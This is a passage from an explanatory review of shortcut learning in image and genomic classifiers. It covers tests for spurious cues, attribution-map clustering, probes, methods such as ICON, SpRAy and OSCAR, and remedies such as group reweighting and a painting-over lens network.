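Removing a cue from a photograph also leaves a gap that the researcher has to fill. A smooth grey patch in place of the background is itself unusual, so the network's output may change because of the patch rather than the missing background. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two kinds of pasted background with the same flaws. Another control is to edit an irrelevant area of the same size and measure how much the output changes.

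Wang and Lu have recently claimed that classifiers can keep using a cue even after its removal. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) measure the effect of a cue $q$ on an image $x$ as

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q}),$$

where $z_c$ is the network's score for the class it originally predicted and $x^{\setminus q}$ is the same image without the cue. They kept only images for which this effect was large enough. Then, instead of editing the image, they edited the network's calculations. They ran the network on both versions and stopped at a chosen layer. At the positions that correspond to the cue, they replaced the original's values with those from the edited image, and let the network finish.

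If $z_c^{(l)}$ is the score after this replacement at layer $l$, the share of the cue's effect that it removes is

$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}.$$

For example, suppose the score is 5 with the cue and 2 without it. A replacement at an early layer that lowers the score to 2.5 removes 83% of the effect, while one at a late layer that lowers it to 4.7 removes only 10%.

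Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car images with misleading backgrounds and neighbouring objects. In 86% to 93% of cases, replacing the representation at the cue's original positions had little effect beyond a certain depth, typically about 60% of the way through the network, because earlier layers had already spread information from the cue to other positions.

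Deleting a cue from the image still removes its influence, because the network then calculates every layer from the edited image, and $W$ is 1 at the input by definition. The finding matters for tests that edit a network's inner layers. If a researcher changes the values at the cue's position in a late layer and the prediction stays the same, the network may still be relying on the cue.

Deleting a cue from the image can also fail if the editing is imperfect or traces of the cue remain elsewhere. When Wang and Lu tried removing cues from test images with an editing tool, the predictions moved most of the way towards those for the clean reference images, but 36% of the original distance remained on Waterbirds and 41% on UrbanCars. These percentages are rough. By definition, an unaltered classifier should keep 100% of the distance, but the reported figure for standard training on Waterbirds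 is 89%.

### Sweeping GC content around a fixed motif

DNA is easier to edit than a photograph, because there is no hole to fill and the researcher can write any sequence. A motif is a short pattern that a particular protein binds to. To test whether a sequence-to-function model responds to GC content rather than to motifs, a researcher can keep a motif fixed and vary the letters around it:

1. Generate a few hundred random background sequences at each of several levels of GC content, say from 30% to 70%.
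2. Run the model on every background as it is.
3. Insert the same motif at the same position in every background and run the model again.
4. Plot the average prediction against GC content, with and without the motif.

If both curves are flat, the model is insensitive to GC content in these sequences. If they rise in parallel, higher GC content raises the prediction by the same amount with or without the motif. If the gap between them changes, the motif's effect on the prediction depends on GC content.

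The curve can rise even if the model doesn't rely on GC content as a shortcut. Many proteins bind to motifs rich in G and C, which appear by chance more often in a GC-rich background. For example, several common proteins bind to GGGCGG. In a random sequence with GC content $g$, the chance of finding this motif at a given position is $(g/2)^6$. The expected number of copies in 1,000 positions is 0.06 at 40% GC content and 0.73 at 60%, more than eleven times as many. The researcher should therefore discard backgrounds that contain known motifs, or the sweep will change the core feature along with the cue.

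An edit to the sequence also has to preserve the spacing within a motif. In *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the binding of the protein REST, whose motif has two halves. The network recovered the known spacing of the halves, which sit either side by side or about 9 to 14 bases apart. An edit that moved them 5 bases apart could weaken the binding itself. Tseng and colleagues report that their design, which makes motifs readable from the network's weights, is robust to changes in the surrounding sequence.

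Random DNA is also unlike anything in the genome. Krützfeldt and colleagues found signs that classifiers can learn to recognise shuffled sequences, so a model may behave differently on invented backgrounds than on real ones. Inserting the motif into real inactive regions with different GC contents would be a useful check. The same design can test for enzyme bias if an enzyme's preferred sequence replaces the motif. GC content is partly a real feature of human regulatory DNA, so a model that responds to it is not necessarily wrong. The sweep measures how large the response is, but showing how large it should be would require laboratory measurements of the same sequences.

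### Why a decodable cue may be unused

To look for a cue inside a network, researchers often train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to detect the cue from the numbers that a layer produces (its representation). Ramos and colleagues did this for JPEG compression. If the probe succeeds, the cue is decodable from the representation, but the network may not use it.

Suppose the last layer of a skin cancer network has two numbers, $h_1$ for signs of melanoma and $h_2$ for the presence of a ruler, and the network's output is $3h_1 + 0h_2$. A probe could detect the ruler perfectly from $h_2$, but covering the ruler would leave the output unchanged because the network doesn't use $h_2$.

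A probe can succeed even when $h_2$ doesn't exist. If most of the melanomas in the test images have a ruler beside them, the probe can predict the ruler from $h_1$. It then measures a correlation in the researcher's chosen images, and the network may contain no separate information about rulers.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, produced this second error deliberately. They trained a network on skin images without a certain microscope artefact, so it could not have learned the artefact as a shortcut. They then inserted the artefact into a growing proportion of test images, mostly of melanomas, which raised its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The probe's score for the artefact also rose, to as much as 12% of the total for all the concepts tested, although the network did not change.

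Their alternative, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains once the other concepts and the correct label are taken into account. It works in three steps:

1. Put all the recorded concepts and the label in one table.
2. Find the combination of these variables and the combination of the layer's numbers that vary together most strongly, subtract them, and repeat until little shared variation is left.
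3. Divide the explained variation among the variables, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each later variable gets credit only for what the earlier ones leave unexplained.

The shares add up to 1:

$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1,$$

where $\text{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share for concept $c_k$, with the label counted among the concepts, and $\sigma^2$ is the share that none of them explains. For example, suppose sex alone would explain 10% of a layer and income alone 6%, but 5 of those 6 points overlap with sex. If sex has the larger weight, it gets 10% and income gets 1%.

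ICON attributed less than 1% of the output explained by the concepts to the artefact in each of the last two layers of the network trained without it, whichever test images were used. That share rose to 43% in networks trained with the artefact in up to 90% of melanoma images. The early layers of both kinds of network encoded the artefact because it was present in the images, but only the networks trained with it carried it through to the output.

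Rane and colleagues also built artificial data in which they knew the importance of each concept, and measured each method's error on a scale from 0 to 1. In the layer just before the output, ICON's error was 0.22, while the best of seven other methods had an error of 0.39. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.15. So ICON's advantage is in the inner layers, where there are many variables.

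A more realistic test used brain scans. A network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A probe detected sex, the drinking label and several health-related traits in the network's final layer. ICON attributed that layer mainly to sex, with drinking adding almost nothing. When the researchers retrained the network on a subset in which sex no longer predicted drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop, but the drop fits ICON's result much better than the probe's.

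For a network that estimates age from brain scans, ICON attributed about 77% of the output to actual age and under 1% to the other recorded concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The team used a statistical test to check whether the prediction depends on each of eight suspected concepts beyond what age and the other concepts explain. The test detected dependence on three, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age. It found no significant dependence on employment status, which the probe had ranked highest.

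ICON assigns shared variation to the strongest variable. This convention was chosen to avoid false alarms, but it will understate a weaker concept that the network does use. A concept that the network encodes nonlinearly may end up in the unexplained share, along with any concept that nobody recorded. Rane and colleagues describe the method as observational and recommend confirming its results with targeted tests.

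Cajas and colleagues give a similar warning about the detection methods in ShortKit-ML. These look for information about a patient attribute $A$ in a representation $E$ beyond what the diagnosis $Y$ explains, which they write as

$$I(E; A \mid Y) > 0.$$

Accounting for the diagnosis removes one source of false alarms, but the formula doesn't include the network's predictions, so it can't distinguish a cue that affects them from one that doesn't. In one chest X-ray collection, RAD-DINO's representations of male and female patients were almost completely linearly separable. This could be harmless, because male and female chests differ, and a network that represents anatomy will also represent that difference.

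A probe's failure to find a cue doesn't rule out a shortcut either. In the same study, probes found sex but missed race, which a clustering method and several other methods flagged. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks encode race in a more scattered or nonlinear form. In artificial data, the false alarms disappeared when a cue was counted as present only if at least 7 of 12 methods flagged it.

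### Changing how strongly the network encodes the cue

Brown and colleagues (2023) found a way to connect encoding with behaviour, which they call shortcut testing. Their network has shared layers and two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for a patient attribute such as age. In simplified form, each training step changes the shared weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda \nabla L_{\text{age}}),$$

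where $\eta$ is the step size and each $L$ is the error of one output. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the shared layers to encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushes them to encode it less. The test then goes as follows:

1. Train many copies of the network with different values of $\lambda$.
2. Train a new classifier on each copy's shared layers to see how well it can predict age from them.
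3. Measure how unequally each copy performs across ages when it makes the diagnosis.
4. Check whether the inequality rises and falls with the encoding of age.

If the inequality changes with how strongly the copies of the network encode age, the network's use of age is a likely cause. If it stays the same, the cause probably lies elsewhere, for instance in poorer images or less accurate labels for some ages. Brown and colleagues applied the test to chest X-rays and skin images, and found that shortcut learning was not responsible for the unfairness in some cases.

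The test suits attributes like age that may be medically relevant. Many diseases become more common with age, so a network may diagnose better when it encodes age. A drop in accuracy after removing age would therefore not mean that age was a shortcut, which is why Brown and colleagues looked at fairness as well as accuracy. But the test needs many training runs. It also assumes that $\lambda$ changes little besides the encoding of age, and pushing age out of the shared layers may also damage features, such as bone density, that change with age and matter for the diagnosis.

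### Auditing the data before training

Researchers can check a data set for likely shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. G-AUDIT, which Drenkow and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates each recorded attribute, such as the hospital, the camera or the patient's sex, on the two properties it needs to become a shortcut. These are utility, or how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, or how well a model can recover the attribute from the input.

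Mutual information is a natural measure of utility. It is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label, in bits. Suppose a collection has 100 malignant and 100 benign skin lesions, with a ruler in 60 of the malignant photographs and 20 of the benign ones. The label has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing whether there is a ruler removes 0.12 bits. To measure detectability, one trains a classifier to detect the ruler. This should be done separately for malignant and benign lesions, because otherwise the classifier could predict the ruler from the lesion, which is the same error that the probe made.

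Here the ruler has some utility and is easy to detect, so it is a strong candidate for a shortcut. The day of the appointment might also predict the label, if a clinic sees urgent cases on Mondays, but it leaves no obvious trace in a photograph. A camera that took the same share of the malignant pictures as of the benign ones may be easy to detect but has no utility, though adding pictures from another clinic could change that.

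Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to skin lesion images, text from health records and intensive care data, and report that it identified subtle biases that people often overlook. The audit doesn't involve a diagnostic model, so it only produces a list of attributes worth testing. It is also hard to say how low a score must be before an attribute is safe, because the networks that Stojnić and colleagues tested were sensitive to compression even though JPEG settings had only a very weak link with ImageNet classes. The audit can't score an attribute that nobody recorded.

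## How do you find a shortcut nobody suspected?

The tests in the previous section all start from a suspected cue. When nobody suspects one, researchers have to find candidate cues in the model or the data and then judge whether each one belongs to the task. They often begin with attribution maps, which score each pixel or DNA base by how much it affected the prediction.

### How attribution maps work

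The simplest maps use the gradient. If $f_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on image $x$, the attribution of pixel $p$ is

$$S_p = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_p}\right|,$$

which is how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. This can miss a cue that the network uses. Suppose the score for "horse" is $\min(1, t+h)$, where $t$ is the evidence from a text tag in the corner and $h$ is the evidence from the animal. If both equal 1, a small change in either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero, even though the tag alone would have produced the full score.

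Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank image $x'$ to the real one:

$$\text{IG}_p = (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_p}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, each gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The tag and the animal therefore get 0.5 each, which adds up to the score of 1.

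Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the score, but it works backwards from the output. If neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, its relevance is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 3 received contributions of 4 and 2 from two inputs, those inputs get relevances of 2 and 1. Repeating this down to the pixels produces the map.

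Reading such maps one at a time is an unreliable way to find a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that the map of an image without the cue can look reasonable even if the model relies on the cue in other images. If a cue appears in 1% of the images, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen maps has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Overlapping cues, such as a background texture and a colour cast, are also hard to tell apart on a map.

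### Clustering the maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. In their example, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

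The team confirmed the shortcut by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the Fisher vector model's confidence that the image showed a horse, but hardly affected the network. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

To avoid reading every map, they developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps together:

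1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are and link each one to its nearest neighbours.
4. Use the links to find clusters.
5. Show examples from each cluster to a person, who decides whether the model's strategy is valid.

Step 4 uses spectral clustering, which calculates the eigenvalues of $L = I - D^{-1}S$. Here $S$ is the matrix of similarities between maps, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the total similarity of each map to the others. If the maps form $k$ separate groups with no links between them, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero. If a few weak links connect the groups, the $k$ smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the next one is clearly larger. The number of eigenvalues before this jump suggests how many strategies the model uses.

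SpRAy found four clusters for the Fisher vector model's horse images. One focused on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other riding surroundings, and two on the source tag, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape. The tag probably has two clusters because its position on the map depends on the shape of the photograph. A cue that could appear anywhere might be scattered over many clusters and be harder to find.

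The aeroplane photographs are better evidence that clustering is necessary than the horse tags, which individual maps had already revealed. The deep network needed square images, so the team had padded the borders. SpRAy revealed that the network was using this padding to recognise aeroplanes, which the team hadn't noticed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes. The padding in those images was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which supports SpRAy's result.

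SpRAy needs a trained model, a set of images and someone who knows the subject, but no list of possible cues. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) made it easier to use on large data sets by plotting the maps as points in two dimensions, with similar maps close together.

Later tests of SpRAy were less encouraging. In the reproducibility study, it handled a simple case where half the zeros in a set of handwritten digits were red, separating the maps that showed reliance on colour from those that showed reliance on shape. But on small data sets with very few counterexamples to the shortcut, it performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance, both of which are often found in medical data.

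### Grouping errors into slices

Another approach starts with the model's mistakes, since a shortcut causes errors when the cue is misleading. A slice is a subset of the data that someone can describe, such as waterbirds on land. Slice discovery uses the model's predictions on a labelled test set to list slices with unusually high error rates for someone to examine.

When the images have metadata, a program can search combinations of recorded values for those where the model makes errors more often, as Sagadeeva and Boehm did in 2021. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 test images, and 24 of those errors are on the 60 photographs taken with a flash at night. The error rate is 40% for these photographs and about 8% for the rest. Without metadata, a program can use a pretrained encoder to find groups of similar images that the model tends to misclassify, and a person or a vision-language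 model can then try to describe what the images have in common. Sohoni and colleagues (2020) and Eyuboglu and colleagues (2022) developed methods that use errors and labels to find such groups.

A search over many slices will find some that look bad by chance. If the true error rate is 10% everywhere, about 13 out of 1,000 slices of 10 images will contain four or more errors. Researchers can guard against this by finding slices in one half of the test data and checking them in the other half. To test the search method itself, they can train a model with a known weakness and see whether the method finds it.

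Slice discovery works only if the test set contains images in which the cue is misleading. As Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, a slice shows which images are at risk but not which cue the model is using, or whether it is using one at all. For example, a model may do worse on night photographs because they are harder to classify.

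### Finding factors linked to the label

In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023), Müller, Roschmann and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the data before training a classifier. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They used a version trained so that each number tends to represent a separate property, such as brightness or orientation.

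They ranked the numbers by how strongly each was linked to the label. One ranking used the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the values of one class would have to move to match those of another. For example, if three bad lemons have the values $-2$, $-1$ and $0$ and three good ones have $1$, $2$ and $3$, the distance is 3. For the other ranking, they trained a linear classifier on all the numbers and added up the sizes of the weights it gave to each:

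$$\text{pred}(z_j) = \sum_c |\theta_{jc}|,$$

where $\theta_{jc}$ is the weight that connects number $j$ to class $c$.

A person must then work out what the highest-ranked numbers mean. The program changes one number while keeping the others fixed and produces a row of reconstructed images. If the lemon grows larger along the row, the number represents zoom, and the person decides whether zoom should matter.

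They tested the method on five image data sets and one of speech recordings, with 10 or 32 numbers per example. The shortcut was always among the top three in both rankings. Most of these shortcuts were already known, such as the background in Waterbirds, and knowing what to look for makes the images easier to interpret. In the lemon data set, bad lemons tended to appear in close-ups and good ones at a distance. This result is better evidence because they believe the shortcut was new.

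Attribution maps also hinted at this, because they highlighted the background for good lemons. The autoencoder also revealed that gender was a shortcut in a set of celebrity portraits, but this was not obvious from the attribution maps, which highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes.

Like the metadata audit in the previous section, this method finds cues that a classifier could use, but it doesn't test whether any classifier uses them. Unlike the audit, it doesn't require anyone to record the cues beforehand. The numbers don't always separate properties cleanly. In a set of chest X-rays, for example, the patient's position changed together with the appearance of the lungs. The reconstructions are also only 128 pixels wide, so they would probably lose the fine traces left by JPEG compression or a particular scanner.

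### Locating a cue within the model

Other methods start with a known attribute, such as sex, and try to find where a model uses it. They can reveal an unexpected part of the image or network, but not an attribute that nobody thought of.

*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a "neuron spurious score", which measures how much a single neuron depends on spurious features. Someone still has to decide which features are spurious. The paper found that convolutional networks and vision transformers only partly separate spurious features from others, and that how well they do so depends on the architecture. If a neuron responds to both rulers and melanomas, switching it off removes evidence about the disease along with the shortcut. Like a successful probe, a high score doesn't prove that the network relies on the cue.

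Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, combined attribution maps from a whole data set. Their method, OSCAR, needs images labelled with both the diagnosis and the suspected attribute. It works as follows:

1. Take the model under test and train two more networks on balanced data. One is a reference that makes the same diagnosis, and the other predicts the attribute.
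2. For every test image, make an attribution map with each network, divide it into regions, and rank the regions by importance.
3. Take each region's median rank across the images, which gives one profile per network.
4. Measure how closely the test model's profile matches the attribute network's, after accounting for what both share with the reference.

Step 4 uses a partial correlation. If $r_{TA}$ is the correlation between the profiles of the test model and the attribute network, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are their correlations with the reference, then

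$$\rho = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

Suppose $r_{TB}$ is 0.5 and $r_{AB}$ is 0.4. If $r_{TA}$ is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.76, which suggests that the model relies on the same regions as the attribute network. If $r_{TA}$ is 0.2, the partial correlation is zero because the reference explains all of the similarity between the model and the attribute network. OSCAR also maps how much each region contributed to the result.

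The team tested OSCAR on planted shortcuts. They trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs in 10,000 chest X-rays, of which only 50 broke the link between fluid and sex. They used the same proportions for hair colour and gender in portraits, and a similar imbalance for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. Partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the team added more counterexamples, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the portraits, while worst-group accuracy rose. After balanced training, a linear probe could still detect gender almost perfectly in the portrait network. This is good evidence that OSCAR comes closer than a probe to measuring how much a network relies on a shortcut.

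OSCAR's statistical tests are less convincing. They calculate $p$-values by shuffling the regions 10,000 times as if the regions were independent, but neighbouring regions of an attribution map usually have similar scores, so the $p$-values are probably too small. Someone with balanced test data could detect the shortcut more simply by comparing accuracy across groups, so OSCAR is mainly useful for showing where the cue might be.

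A single map for the whole data set can hide cues that appear in different places in different images. Achara and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated a shortcut map and a task map for each image. They then sorted the images into eight groups using non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each image as a mixture of a few recurring patterns. A person receives each group's typical images, average maps and error rate. On chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns centred on the breast shadow or areas below the lungs, while the task patterns centred on the lungs. In one group of portraits, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical images, and most showed blond men.

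To validate the groups, they planted correlations in five data sets. They estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained well over 20% of the errors, so the groups can help people decide which images to inspect.

Evidence that the maps locate the shortcut itself is weaker. Hiding the task regions usually reduced accuracy more than hiding random ones, as expected. Hiding the shortcut regions often left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but it did not consistently narrow the gap between the best and worst groups, and on Waterbirds the gap widened. The calculation also gives a region a positive score when both the test model and the attribute network rank it lower than expected, so a highlighted region may be one that both networks mostly ignore.

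### Can people spot an unknown cue?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what it is. They examined attribution maps, concept activation and training point ranking. Concept activation measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It represents the concept as a direction in the network's inner layers, and some removal methods delete such directions. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

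They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to the class with the planted cue, and as normal if none of the cues changed more than 10%. The table shows results for the tag in hand X-rays, which the models used to estimate bone age. Similarity runs from about 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones, and the "ideal map" highlights only the tag. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method.

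| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when a model relies on it (first row), but they highlight it only slightly less when the model ignores it (second row), so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

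The last row represents a developer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this person would not discover the shortcut from the maps. By their own rule of thumb, though, 0.37 is only weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ. But a developer with one model has nothing to compare it with, and the difference would not point to a tag that isn't in the image.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

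| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the shortcut model, although maps and concept activation made them more doubtful, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3. The median was below the middle of the scale only for people who had both a warning and concept activation. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation when the cue is unknown, argues that some of them may be effective.

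The successes of OSCAR and its successor on planted shortcuts don't contradict this result, because their users have to name the attribute in advance. SpRAy's discovery of the aeroplane padding is a better counterexample. Clustering, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test, avoids part of the problem because it covers every image, including those with the cue. But it can't recover a cue, such as the blur, that the individual maps don't show. A better test of clusters and slices would give them to people who don't know which cue the researchers planted.

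### Patterns in DNA

Attribution maps also work on DNA, with a score for each base. One common method, in silico mutagenesis, replaces each base in turn and records how much the prediction changes. Since people can't recognise a protein's binding site as easily as a horse, researchers need a way to combine thousands of these maps into patterns they can name. A widely used program for this, TF-MoDISco, works roughly as follows:

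1. Find short stretches with unusually high attribution scores.
2. Compare the stretches with each other, in both reading directions of the DNA, and group similar ones.
3. Align the stretches in each group and average their letters and scores to obtain a motif.
4. Compare each motif with a database of known binding patterns.

The user supplies a model and a set of sequences, and receives a list of motifs with how often each occurred. The list can reveal an unsuspected shortcut if the cue is a short pattern. For example, if a model relies on enzyme bias, one of the motifs may match the enzyme's preferred sequence rather than a protein's binding site.

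Overall composition leaves no such pattern. Suppose a model's score for a 1,000-base sequence rises by 0.002 for every G or C, and by 1 if a certain 8-base motif is present. In a sequence with 60% GC content, the Gs and Cs contribute 1.2 in total, more than the motif does. But each base of the motif contributes about 0.125, more than 60 times as much as a G or C elsewhere. The attribution map therefore shows a sharp peak at the motif, and TF-MoDISco returns only the motif. A researcher could find the GC contribution by adding up the attributions for each letter outside the motifs.

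Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, argue that genomics researchers rarely check whether attributions are reliable. They used a language model to survey 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that used interpretability methods. A manual check of 100 papers agreed with the model's answers 98% of the time. They found that 86% of the papers used only one method, nearly half judged the results by eye, and fewer than 3% tested them in a laboratory. Most papers reported only one to three successful examples and typically did not mention failures.

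They also compared five interpretability methods on three DNA models that predict where proteins bind. The methods often disagreed. Across all positions, the highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.37. For each method's top 20 positions, the pair that agreed most had an average Jaccard similarity (shared positions divided by all positions on either list) of 0.49, which means that about 13 of the 20 positions were the same.

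They tested the explanations against biology by measuring how much the stretch with the highest attribution in each sequence overlapped a known binding site, on a scale from 0 to 1. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive motif, the median overlap was above 0.5 for every method on the model they report in most detail. For SP1, which binds in GC-rich DNA, and TBP, which binds in AT-rich DNA, most scores were close to zero.

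Zhou and colleagues suggest that overall composition confuses the explanations. Alternatively, the models themselves may have relied on composition. The negative examples matched the positives in length and chromosome, but Zhou and colleagues don't mention matching GC content, which Krützfeldt and colleagues had found to matter. If a model recognises SP1 sites partly by counting G and C, a map that fails to highlight the motif may be accurate. Hiding the highest-ranked positions barely changed the predictions for either protein, as we would expect if the evidence were spread over the whole sequence. A GC sweep, or retraining with better-matched negatives, could help distinguish the two possibilities.

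Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three methods, comparing them with random scores and shuffled sequences, and reporting results for all test sequences instead of a few examples. Agreement between methods would not rule out a shortcut based on sequence composition, since they could all highlight the same motif and miss the many small contributions around it. They also recommend testing GC-rich and AT-rich sequences separately, which is more useful for detecting such a shortcut.

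## How are shortcuts removed from image classifiers?

Researchers have tried to remove shortcuts at every stage of building a classifier, from collecting the images to editing the finished network. The methods differ most in how much labelling they need. Some need every training image labelled for the spurious cue, while others need these labels for a few dozen images or none.

Most of the results below come from the people who proposed each method. Scores from different papers are not comparable. For example, standard training scores 32% on the worst group of Waterbirds in one of these papers and 73% in another, partly because the teams differed in pretraining and how they chose settings. It is safer to compare each method with standard training in the same paper.

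### Balancing and altering the images

The simplest remedy is to make the cue useless during training. A developer could keep equal numbers of images from all four Waterbirds groups, but the smallest group has only 56, so this would leave 224 of the 4,795 images. Weighting the groups keeps every image. If group $g$ has $n_g$ images out of $N$, the weight that gives each of the four groups equal influence is

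$$w_g = \frac{N}{4\,n_g}.$$

Each waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795 / (4 × 56) = 21.4, each landbird on water 6.5, each waterbird on water 1.1, and each landbird on land 0.34. On the weighted training set, the background rule scores 50% instead of 95%. In the two-feature example from the section on why networks learn shortcuts, the same weighting would make the gradient on the cue exactly zero from the first step onward.

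Sagawa and colleagues got the same effect by drawing training images from each group equally often. Compared with standard training, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. This method needs every training image to be labelled with the cue's value. It also stops working if the network memorises the training set, because a loss of zero stays zero however heavily it is weighted.

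Augmentation adds altered copies of the images. The repainted ImageNet photographs that taught a network to follow shape are one example. Another is LISA, which Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe in their survey of methods. LISA blends pairs of images and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

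The two images in a blend have either the same label and different cue values, or the same cue value and different labels. For example, an equal blend of a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land has a mixed background but is still labelled "waterbird". An equal blend of a waterbird and a landbird, both on land, has a land background and a label halfway between the classes. In both cases the background predicts the label poorly. The developer must know each image's background to choose the pairs.

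### Painting over small cues

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, proposed a method that needs only class labels. They put a second network, the "lens", in front of the classifier to paint over whatever the classifier relies on. One part of the lens produces a mask $A$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and another part produces replacement pixels $R$. The classifier then receives

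$$I' = A\cdot R + (1-A)\cdot I,$$

where $I$ is the original image. The classifier learns to reduce its error while the lens learns to increase it. To stop the lens from painting over the whole picture, the team limited the size of the mask network and added the penalty

$$\max(\rho, \bar{A}) - \rho,$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average of the mask and $\rho$ is the share of the image that the lens can change for free. On small photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, they set $\rho$ to 2.5%, or about 26 pixels.

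At first the two networks got stuck in a cycle. Once the lens removed a cue, the classifier stopped relying on it, so the lens stopped removing it and the classifier began relying on it again. The team reduced this problem by also giving the classifier the original images.

Researchers planted spurious cues in the training images and tested the classifiers on images without them. The smaller images came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and the larger ones were greyscale ImageNet photographs of geese and pelicans.

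| Planted cue | Accuracy without lens | Accuracy with lens |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: none | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10: dot whose colour gives the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10: dot whose position gives the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans: none | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Geese and pelicans: logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans: watermark across the image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens worked well on small cues but recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the watermark. This is expected, since the method assumes that shortcuts are small and core features are large. Müller and colleagues leave backgrounds to future work. The assumption could also fail when the core feature is small. For example, the lens might paint over a small tumour in a chest X-ray as if it were a shortcut.

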